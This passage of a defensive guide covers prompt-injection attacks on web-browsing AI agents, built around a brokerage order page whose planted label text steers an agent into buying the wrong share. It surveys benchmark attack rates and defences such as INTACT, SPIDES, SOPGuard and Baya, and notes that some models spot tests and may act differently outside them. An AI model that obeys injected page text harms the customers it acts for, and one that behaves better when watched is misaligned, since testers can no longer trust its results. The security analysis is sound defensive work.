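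**One step or the whole task.** In Han and colleagues' tests with SeeAct, the attack succeeded at the targeted step in 90.0% of cases and led to a completed purchase or booking in 86.9%. This gap is far smaller than in WASP because the agent could continue the user's task after choosing the wrong listing, whereas WASP's attacks require the agent to abandon its task and complete a new one. The share swap resembles the wrong listing, so a one-step test gives a reasonable first estimate for it, unless a later confirmation stops the order.

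A whole-task test also includes runs in which the agent fails before it reaches the injected text. In one StakeBench experiment, an attack succeeded in 97.2% of runs that began at the injected text, but in 70.8% of runs that began on the shop's home page. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to agents that failed on the way. If agents that reached the text were equally likely to obey it in both cases, about 73% of the full runs reached it (70.8 / 97.2). The attack would probably succeed more often against an agent that navigates better.

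For the contractor's attack, the clearest definition of success is an order for NVIDIA in the brokerage's test system. The tester should also record whether the model named NVIDIA and whether the browser typed it. If the model named it but no order followed, the tester can tell from the records whether the harness, the website or a confirmation step prevented the purchase.

### Record who is harmed

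StakeBench separates attacks aimed at users, sellers and the shopping platform, and records whether the agent still completed the user's task. A single success rate doesn't show who an attack harms or whether anyone would notice.

Attacks on users succeeded in about half of all runs but disrupted the user's task in only about 19%. Attacks on sellers, such as false reviews or cancelled orders, succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs and disrupted the user's task in 35% to 39%. A user who checks only that the agent finished the task would miss many attacks on users.

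The brokerage needs the same distinction. If the agent buys the correct share but reveals the customer's plans to sell a house, the customer still sees a successful order. If hidden text makes the agent get stuck, the customer misses the purchase even though the attacker gains nothing. If the brokerage uses hidden text to promote its own savings account, competing banks may lose more than the customer.

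Wang and colleagues conclude in StakeBench that harm to the platform is almost universal. This result needs more careful interpretation because it partly follows from their decision to label every indirect attack on a user or seller as harming the platform too.

### Report the uncertainty

EIA's best result was a 70% success rate on 177 steps. For a measured rate p from n independent trials, an approximate 95% interval is

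p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.70 and n = 177, the interval is about 63% to 77%. It covers only chance variation among similar steps. A different model, harness or attacker could change the rate by far more than seven percentage points.

Trials are seldom fully independent. StakeBench runs each agent 468 times with indirect injections, but those runs come from only 13 attack templates, with 36 runs each. If runs of the same template tend to have the same result, they contain less information than 468 separate attacks. A common correction divides n by

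1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ were 0.2, for example, the 468 runs would be worth about 59 independent ones. The interval around the 53% success rate for Browser Use with GPT-5 would widen from about 48–58% to 40–66%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that three repeats of each case are too few for an interval for each template.

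Scoring is another source of error. StakeBench used GPT-5 to judge the runs, and human reviewers who checked half of them agreed with its verdicts on attack success 90.66% of the time. If all the disagreements went in one direction, the success rate in that half would be wrong by about nine percentage points. Scoring the share swap with a rule that reads the final order from the test system avoids this problem.

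Finally, the tester should convert the rate per exposure into the risk from repeated use. With a 1% rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent exposures is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The test with no success in 50 trials is much less reassuring when the agent faces many exposures. If exposures are independent, a success rate at the test's upper bound of 5.8% would give a 99.75% chance of at least one success in 100 exposures. Real exposures may not be independent, because a label that fails on one customer's agent will probably fail on the next customer's identical agent. The calculation fits best when the agent meets many different attacks.

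### Results for current commercial agents

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes tests in coding and computer-use settings without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection evaluation in the card, but Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.

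These are comparisons with an older model, so a defender can't use them to estimate the risk for the order page. That estimate would require the success rate with and without safeguards, the number of attempts and the attacker's access. It is also unclear from the comparisons whether the attacker could hide text in a page's HTML or owned the site. Unless a vendor's detailed results cover those cases, a defender should treat the contractor's attack as untested.

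*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the release of newer models on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on their system card, lists a section on prompt injection in agents in its contents. For these models, that part of the card is a better starting point than the figures for Opus 5.5.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two new models say they suspect a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic considers their behaviour outside tests harder to predict as a result. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, an obviously artificial brokerage page will make it look safer than it is. The copy should therefore have realistic names, prices and account histories.

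Yin and colleagues report more informative rates for OpenAI's 2026 models because they also state the attacker's access and the number of texts, but they didn't measure those rates on web agents.

An attack success rate measured on a model also may not hold for a product that uses it. In StakeBench, switching the backend from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attack success rate by 27 percentage points in the agent NanoBrowser, but by less than one point in Browser Use. The brokerage and the agent's builder need results for the complete agent that customers run.

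### Signs of a weak test

The easiest sign that an attack success rate is out of date is that the test used old models, as AdvAgent's did. Low rates go out of date as well as high ones, especially if the old agent was not capable enough to finish what the attacker asked. The paper's date is a poor guide to the age of the models, because the October 2026 study by Han and colleagues used open models that were already several generations old.

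Fixed attack texts are a bigger problem when a vendor claims that a defence works. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. The test report should record who tried to adapt the attack, what they knew about the defence and how many attempts they had.

Without a baseline on clean pages, an agent that barely works can look secure. Han and colleagues tried giving page elements random identifiers as a defence, which cut their attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%. It also cut the agent's accuracy on clean pages from 100% to 15.9%. Someone who saw only the attack results might install the defence without realising that the agent could rarely shop correctly.

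The last sign is that the attacker has more access in the experiment than in the scenario. Evtimov and colleagues object to tests that give the attacker too much power. For the brokerage, the simplest check is to log in with the contractor's account and try to make the same change to the order page. If the account can't make the change, the experiment tested an attacker with more access than the contractor has.

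## Assign defences to the site operator and the agent builder

The brokerage, not the agent's builder, decides what its order page contains and can lock its package versions. The builder decides what the agent may do after reading the page, so the brokerage can't stop a customer's agent from copying an email into a form. A threat model should therefore name the party responsible for each defence and the attackers that the defence doesn't stop.

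### Lock package versions and delay updates

A lockfile keeps a bad version out only until somebody updates the lockfile, and some install commands can change it as a side effect. The brokerage's build server should use a command such as `npm ci`, which installs exactly the recorded versions and stops if the lockfile and the package list don't match.

The developers can also refuse to install any version younger than a chosen age. The package manager pnpm has a setting for this, which covers indirect dependencies such as the highlighter too. A one-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions of chalk, axios and the DuckDB packages, because none stayed on npm for more than about nine hours.

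The wait helps only if somebody else finds the problem before it ends. The malicious version of art-template was available for more than five weeks, so even a 30-day wait would have let it in. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the team needs a way to approve urgent ones by hand.

### Review labels as well as code

A reviewer who reads every code change may never see a new accessibility label, because many companies keep that text in a separate editing system. The brokerage should require a second person to approve text on the order page, as it does for code.

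An automated test can help the reviewer. It opens the finished page in a browser, lists the role, name and description of every element an agent could use, and compares the result with an approved list:

```
combobox "Company or ticker"    (no description)
textbox "Number of shares"      (no description)
button "Review order"           (no description)
```

If the contractor adds a sentence to the stock box, the list changes and the test fails until somebody reads the sentence. The test has to run after every text change, not only when the developers release new code. It should also compare comments and metadata, which some harnesses pass to the model.

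The test reads the page after its scripts have run, so it may also catch a package that rewrites a label. It will miss a package that stays inactive until it detects the brokerage's real web address. It also can't stop a dishonest owner, who can approve any text.

### Restrict outside scripts and frames

An integrity hash would stop a new owner of the analytics company's domain from replacing a fixed script. But the hash only checks that the file hasn't changed, so the browser will still accept a script that was already malicious when the developers computed the hash. The hash also doesn't cover other scripts that the approved one loads.

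Hashes don't protect against a contaminated package in the brokerage's own bundle. If the build process computes the hash from the finished bundle, which already contains the malicious highlighter, the bundle will match its hash and pass the browser's check.

If the analytics script changes too often to pin with a hash, the brokerage can host a fixed copy on its own server and review each update before replacing it. The brokerage then has to install the analytics company's security fixes itself. A simpler option is to leave analytics off the order page.

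A content security policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a site sends to the browser with each page. For example:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
  default-src 'self';
  script-src 'self' https://analytics.example;
  connect-src 'self' https://analytics.example;
  frame-src https://chat.example;
  form-action 'self'
```

These rules allow scripts only from the brokerage and the analytics company, and limit where the page can send data. They would have blocked the outside script that art-template added to pages. They would also make it harder for EIA's script to send a stolen phone number to an unfamiliar server. However, an attacker may still be able to send it through an account with the permitted analytics company.

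A CSP can't stop the share swap, because it doesn't restrict the words in a label and has to allow the agent's order. Iqbal also notes that websites have been slow to adopt CSPs and often implement them incompletely, so an agent's builder can't assume a site has one.

An advert or chat widget belongs in a frame from its own origin, where its code can't edit the order form. With the `sandbox` attribute, the frame also can't run scripts, submit forms, open pop-ups or send the main page to another address unless the brokerage grants exceptions. If a widget needs scripts, the brokerage can allow only scripts. The agent may still read text displayed in the frame. Keeping adverts off the order page removes their text too.

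### Check the page that customers receive

A clean source repository doesn't guarantee that customers' browsers receive a clean page, so the brokerage can open the live order page with a test account, wait for the page's scripts to run, and compare the accessibility tree with the approved list. It should do this from several networks, using common web agents as well as an ordinary browser, because a malicious server or script may show its text only to agents.

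The attacker may also recognise the test account. Monitoring code in real customers' browsers avoids that problem, but it runs with the same rights as the malicious package, so the package might disable it. The brokerage's own order records are one source of evidence that an outside attacker can't easily edit. A sudden rise in NVIDIA orders from customers who use agents would be a reason to inspect the page.

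The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, already requires some of this. Since 31 March 2025, companies have had to keep a list of the scripts on their payment pages, justify and authorise each one, and have a way to ensure its integrity. They must also check for unauthorised changes to scripts and security-related headers as the browser receives them, normally at least once a week.

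The standard was designed to protect card data, so it may not cover an order page that uses cash already in a customer's account, and its script rules don't require anyone to review accessibility labels. A weekly check is also likely to miss a short attack. If a daily build leaves a contaminated page online for 24 hours, a check at a random time each week has only a 24/168, or 14%, chance of happening while the page is online.

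### INTACT records who wrote each element

Iqbal's INTACT gives the agent a record of which script made each change to a page, which the browser doesn't normally keep. Before the page loads, INTACT adds code that intercepts the functions scripts use to create, insert and change elements. When a script calls one of these functions, INTACT identifies the script by reading the call stack, the list of functions currently running. If a script generates more code, INTACT traces the new code back to it. INTACT treats any change it can't trace as untrusted.

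Iqbal tested this on the home pages of 1,270 popular websites in September 2026. On an average page, the browser's own records attributed 10.0% of elements to third parties, while INTACT attributed 22.7%. The browser credited 58.7% of third-party elements to the site, including 92.2% of those that could submit a form. Third-party scripts had also changed the site's own elements on 65.8% of pages.

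On the order page, INTACT would detect a change to the stock box's label by the analytics script. It would probably miss the same change by the contaminated highlighter, because it identifies a script's owner by web domain and the bundle containing the highlighter comes from the brokerage's domain.

### INTACT plans one element at a time

INTACT also tries to keep the text of one element from affecting what the agent does with another, by separating the decisions.

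1. It divides the page's code into chunks of about 1,500 characters and asks the model which ones might contain what the task needs. If several qualify, the model chooses one.
2. It goes through that chunk one element at a time. The model sees the user's request, the current element's markup, and a log of earlier operations that contains no text from other elements.
3. The model decides whether the task needs the element and, if so, whether to click, type or select, and with what value.
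4. The harness checks whether the element allows that operation, using 76 rules based mainly on its HTML tag and attributes. A paragraph, for example, can't be clicked unless it is inside a link or button.
5. If the element belongs to a third party, the harness asks the user before acting.

The harness, not the model, links each decision to an element, so a note in an advert can't make the agent press "Review order". The model isn't deciding about that button when it processes the note.

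But a label can still mislead the agent about the element it describes. The stock box's label contains the contractor's text, and the model reads that label when it decides what to type there. Typing is permitted in a text box, and the harness doesn't compare the typed name with the user's request. The user would get a consent request only if INTACT had recognised the label's author as a third party.

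### How INTACT performed, and what it cost

Iqbal added one attack to each of 1,091 pages and instructed the model, GPT-6-Luna, to obey injected text. The test therefore measured how well INTACT's design limited a model that was already following injected instructions. A planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks, while 12.8% succeeded against INTACT's planner.

INTACT was much better at stopping text that pointed to another element than at stopping attacks that drew the agent to a box or button the attacker had added. The whole-page planner followed 74.1% of the first kind and INTACT followed 1.5%. For the second kind, the rates were 72.0% and 24.2%. Most of INTACT's failures on the second kind were clicks on a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form.

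The 12.8% figure represents 140 attacks, but it isn't a rate of completed attacks. The harness would reject eight of the 140 because they involved clicking plain text, and the other 132 would reach the user as requests for consent. If users approved half of those requests, about 6% of all the attacks would get past both INTACT and the user.

INTACT wouldn't interrupt the user often during normal work. In Iqbal's test without attacks, 979 of the 1,091 tasks needed no consent for third-party elements. About half of the other 112 involved cookie notices and similar consent dialogs.

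The median planning time rose from 2.5 seconds to 83.2 seconds, and a typical task took about 34 times as long to plan. Model costs roughly doubled, from $0.0021 to $0.0045 per task. Iqbal estimates that making the model calls in parallel would reduce the median time to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version.

Iqbal reports that INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks. These were 40 tasks for which a language model rated the whole-page plan suitable and INTACT's plan unsuitable. The same model had generated the plans, and nobody carried them out. It rated both plans for only 611 tasks, and 40 is 6.5% of those, so the true disruption rate could be higher than 3.7%.

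### Masking untrusted regions

Untrusted Content Masking (UCM) prevents the model that chooses actions from seeing the parts of a page that outsiders can write, such as reviews and adverts. The site's owner or a language model has to label these parts. If the task requires information from a labelled part, a separate model with no tools reads that part and returns a restricted value, such as a number or a choice from a list.

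Chow and colleagues tested UCM on GitLab, where it blocked all 48 attacks and completed 75.3% of 154 ordinary tasks. It cost an average of $4.01 and took 469 seconds per task. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a stronger attacker, who could dictate a model's answer whenever the model had read hostile text. Of these attacks, 4.6% to 6.8% succeeded against UCM. For example, a false price is still a number, so it can pass through the restricted channel and affect what the agent buys.

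Masking also depends on accurate labels. In a test that Iqbal cites, a single wrong label raised the success rate of attacks against UCM from zero to 6%. A prompt-based defence did only slightly worse, at 8%. On the order page, the contractor's label would look like the brokerage's own text, so UCM would probably leave it visible.

### SPIDES and information-flow control

Information-flow control labels data and checks the labels before the data can affect an action or be sent to another site. In SPIDES, the user lists the sites whose operators they trust. Those operators label each element as trusted or untrusted and specify who may read it. SPIDES treats all content from other sites as untrusted and public.

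The agent's context, meaning everything the model has read so far, has labels too. If I is an element's trust label and R is its set of permitted readers, SPIDES hides the element when

(I_ctx = trusted and I = untrusted) or R_ctx ⊄ R

Here I_ctx and R_ctx are the labels of the context. Suppose the order page includes a customer's comment about Microsoft. The brokerage has labelled it untrusted, so the model sees only a placeholder. The model can have an isolated second model process the comment, or it can reveal the comment in its own context, which makes the whole context untrusted for the rest of the task.

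SPIDES then applies two rules. An action that might use the customer's account, such as pressing "Place order", can go ahead only if no untrusted data has influenced it. For an action that only sends data, it is also enough that the receiving site o may read that data:

o ∈ R_arg ∩ R_ctx

R_arg is the set of readers permitted to see the hidden data in the action. If an action breaks the rules, SPIDES prompts the user for approval. An agent that has read the comment therefore needs approval to issue the share action, but an agent that never opens the comment does not.

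Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites they built for the purpose, with 56 tasks and 56 attacks. No attack succeeded with any of the five models. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task.

The result of no successful attacks depends on correct labels, a user who always recognises an unsafe request, and page elements that nobody has tampered with. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that supply-chain attacks undermine SPIDES and leave them to other defences. The default setting worsens this weakness because SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public. A contaminated highlighter could change the stock box's label without marking the new text as untrusted.

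SPIDES also offers limited protection for the user's request. In these tests, Zverev and colleagues labelled the request as readable by every site, so if a customer mentioned selling a house, the label wouldn't stop the agent from typing that into the brokerage's page. Private documents supplied with the request had stricter labels.

### A same-origin policy for agents

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents carry data between sites that the browser keeps apart. With GPT-5.4 in the open-source browser BrowserOS, attacks written by a form's owner obtained data from another site in 81% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of data. Attacks in Reddit posts and comments succeeded in 3% to 42% of runs.

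The agent sometimes copied another site's data even without an attacker. It did so in every run when a page displayed that site's content in a frame and the user asked for a summary in a text box.

Their defence, SOPGuard, records the origin of everything the agent reads. When the agent is about to type text x into a page w, SOPGuard compares the origins behind the text, O_x, with the page's origin, o(w). It asks the user for approval if

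there is an origin in O_x that differs from o(w)

The difficult part is tracing text that the agent has rewritten or summarised back to its origins. SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to identify which earlier material it used. The answers were fairly accurate. For GPT-5.4 and o3, the predicted and correct sets of origins overlapped by at least 0.955 on a scale from 0 to 1.

SOPGuard reduced the rate of unauthorised transfers to zero in Wang and colleagues' benchmark and increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant loss in task performance, though five runs per setting could be too few to detect a small one. They also tested five detectors that look for injected text, and none kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. One missed at most 1% of the malicious pages but flagged up to 44% of clean ones.

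SOPGuard works even if the receiving site's owner is hostile, but only when data crosses from one site to another. It wouldn't detect the share swap, where the agent reads a label on the brokerage's page and types a name into the same page. It probably wouldn't protect the user's full request either, because the request didn't come from a website and so has no origin to compare. In Zverev and colleagues' broader tests, 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard.

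### Write the program before reading the page

Chow and colleagues take the opposite approach to an agent that chooses its next step after each page. Their system, Baya, writes a complete program from the user's request and a description of the site's functions, before it sees any live content. For the brokerage, the program might be:

```
stock = find_stock("Microsoft")
place_order(stock, shares=1)
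```

Text on the live site can supply values to this program or determine which of its existing branches runs, but it can't add a new operation. If the program fails, Baya can rewrite it up to three times, using error messages that must not contain website content.

Across three models and 581 tasks, Baya completed an average of 77.8% of tasks. An agent that used only a browser completed 55.1%, and one that also had Baya's functions completed 66.7%. Baya therefore didn't sacrifice usefulness overall, though it did worse in some settings. In forum tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 61.1% of users' tasks under attack, while the browser-only agent completed 100%.

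None of the attacks from the WASP benchmark diverted Baya. The same attacks diverted the browser agent in 25.5% of cases and the agent with both kinds of access in 16.2%. An agent counts as diverted if it began to follow the attacker's instructions. Agents completed the attacker's goal in at most 5.6% of cases for any combination of model and website.

Baya cost $0.70 and took 327 seconds per task on average, compared with $0.16 and 60 seconds for the browser agent. Someone also has to build the functions for each website. Chow and colleagues did this by hand and didn't include that work in the cost.

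Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most web tasks could work this way. They examined 860 tasks on six test sites and judged that 81% needed no model while the program ran. The rest needed one only to interpret text. The analysis assumes that every site has complete and trustworthy functions, but the forum's existing interface covered only 33% of the tasks there. They also warn that a model building these functions from live pages could read an injected instruction and write it into a function that many later tasks use.

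This design could protect the order even if the page contains a malicious package. If `place_order` calls the brokerage's server directly, the page's scripts never run. But when the server has no suitable function, Baya operates the website through a browser, where a malicious script could alter the order.

### Compare the agent designs

These results come from different tasks and attackers, so the table can't rank the designs by attack success rate.

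| Design | Attack result | Effect on tasks | Reported cost | What the site must have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTACT | 12.8% got through the planner, at most as consent requests | A model judged 3.7% disrupted | 2.1 times the money and 34 times the planning time | Nothing |
| UCM | 0% on GitLab, 4.6% to 6.8% with a stronger attacker | 75.3% completed on GitLab | $4.01 and 469 seconds per task | Labels on untrusted regions |
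| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1% to 86.1% completed | 1.84 approvals per completed task | Trust and reader labels |
| SOPGuard | 0% for transfers between sites, 53.2% to 73.2% in a broader test | No significant change | 2.07% to 5.79% more running time | Nothing |
| Baya | 0% | 77.8% completed | $0.70 and 327 seconds per task | A complete set of functions |

The last column may matter more than the attack rates to a builder whose agent visits unfamiliar sites. INTACT and SOPGuard work without the site's help. SPIDES and Baya suit a smaller group of known sites, where somebody can maintain the labels or functions.

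### Match each defence to an attacker

The next table shows which attack routes the defences block. Several entries are inferences from a defence's design, because none of these studies tested a contaminated package or a hostile site owner changing an order.

| Defence | Site owner | Contaminated package | Live script | Advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked versions and delayed updates | No | Yes, if somebody finds the bad version in time | No | No |
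| Review of text and labels | No, but it can stop a contractor | Only if the change appears in testing | Only if the change appears in testing | Only if the brokerage reviews adverts |
| Integrity hash | No | No | Yes, for a fixed script that was honest | No |
| Content security policy | No | Limits outside scripts and destinations for data | Limits outside scripts and destinations for data | Doesn't restrict the advert's words |
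| Sandboxed frame | No | No, if the package is in the main page | Yes, if the service can work inside the frame | Protects the form, but the agent may read the advert |
| Monitoring of the delivered page | No | Yes, if the monitor sees the malicious version | Yes, if the monitor sees the malicious version | Yes, if the monitor sees the same advert |
| INTACT | No | Probably not | Asks before using an element the script changed | Asks before using the advert |
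| UCM | No | Only if the labels cover the changed text | Only if the labels cover the changed text | Yes, with correct labels |
| SPIDES | Only if the user hasn't listed the site as trusted | No | No, if it edits the trusted page | Yes, with correct labels |
| SOPGuard | Data from other sites only | Data from other sites only | Data from other sites only | Data from other sites only |
| Baya | No | Yes, if the program bypasses the page | Yes, if the program bypasses the page | Yes, for added operations |

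INTACT, UCM and Baya trust the site's operator, and SPIDES trusts the operators on the user's list. A customer's brokerage would have to be on that list, because SPIDES assumes users have accounts only on trusted sites. That trust extends to the contaminated package whenever its code arrives as part of the brokerage's own.

Piet and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that attacking users would damage a site owner's reputation. This argument is reasonable when the attack is theft by a well-known brokerage, but less convincing when it is hidden text that promotes the brokerage's own savings account. It doesn't apply to a contractor who wants to make money and disappear.

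### Limit what a hostile site can gain

When the site is hostile, the remaining defences have to work outside its control. A spending limit on the brokerage's own site does not protect against a dishonest owner, but a bank can limit payments to the brokerage, and the customer can keep only a small balance there. Neither measure stops the agent from buying one share of the wrong company at a similar price.

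The agent's builder can add a narrower rule for that by having the harness record "Microsoft, one share" before the agent opens the page and reject any order that differs. The harness should check the request that leaves the browser, because a script might replace the company after the agent has typed the correct name. ceLLMate works at this level and blocks requests that don't fit the task. As Zverev and colleagues point out, it doesn't track whether hostile text influenced a request that it allows, so a rule that permits buying any share would miss the swap. Once a correct order reaches the brokerage, no rule in the agent can stop the site's owner from changing it.

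Separating sites limits what else the owner can reach. The builder can run the brokerage task in a fresh browser profile with no access to the customer's email and no history from earlier tasks. The builder should also give the agent only the information needed for the order, so that a hidden instruction can't extract the customer's plans to sell a house. Separation is inconvenient for tasks across several sites, such as copying a balance into a spreadsheet. SOPGuard allows those tasks but depends on the user to approve each transfer.

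User confirmation is the last check in most of these designs, but the studies give little evidence of how well it works. Zverev and colleagues assume an ideal user, and Iqbal counts requests without testing how people answer them. The reported rate for SPIDES is 1.84 approvals per task, so someone who completed ten tasks a day would answer about 18 requests. People who see frequent warnings often stop reading them, so a builder should require confirmation only for purchases, transfers of private data and other actions that are hard to undo.

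A prompt such as "Allow the agent to continue?" doesn't help a customer notice that the agent is buying the wrong share. The harness should show "Buy 1 share of NVIDIA" beside the customer's original request for Microsoft. It should take these order details from the data the browser is about to send. If it copies the company name from the page, a hostile site owner can make the confirmation show "Microsoft" while submitting an order for NVIDIA.
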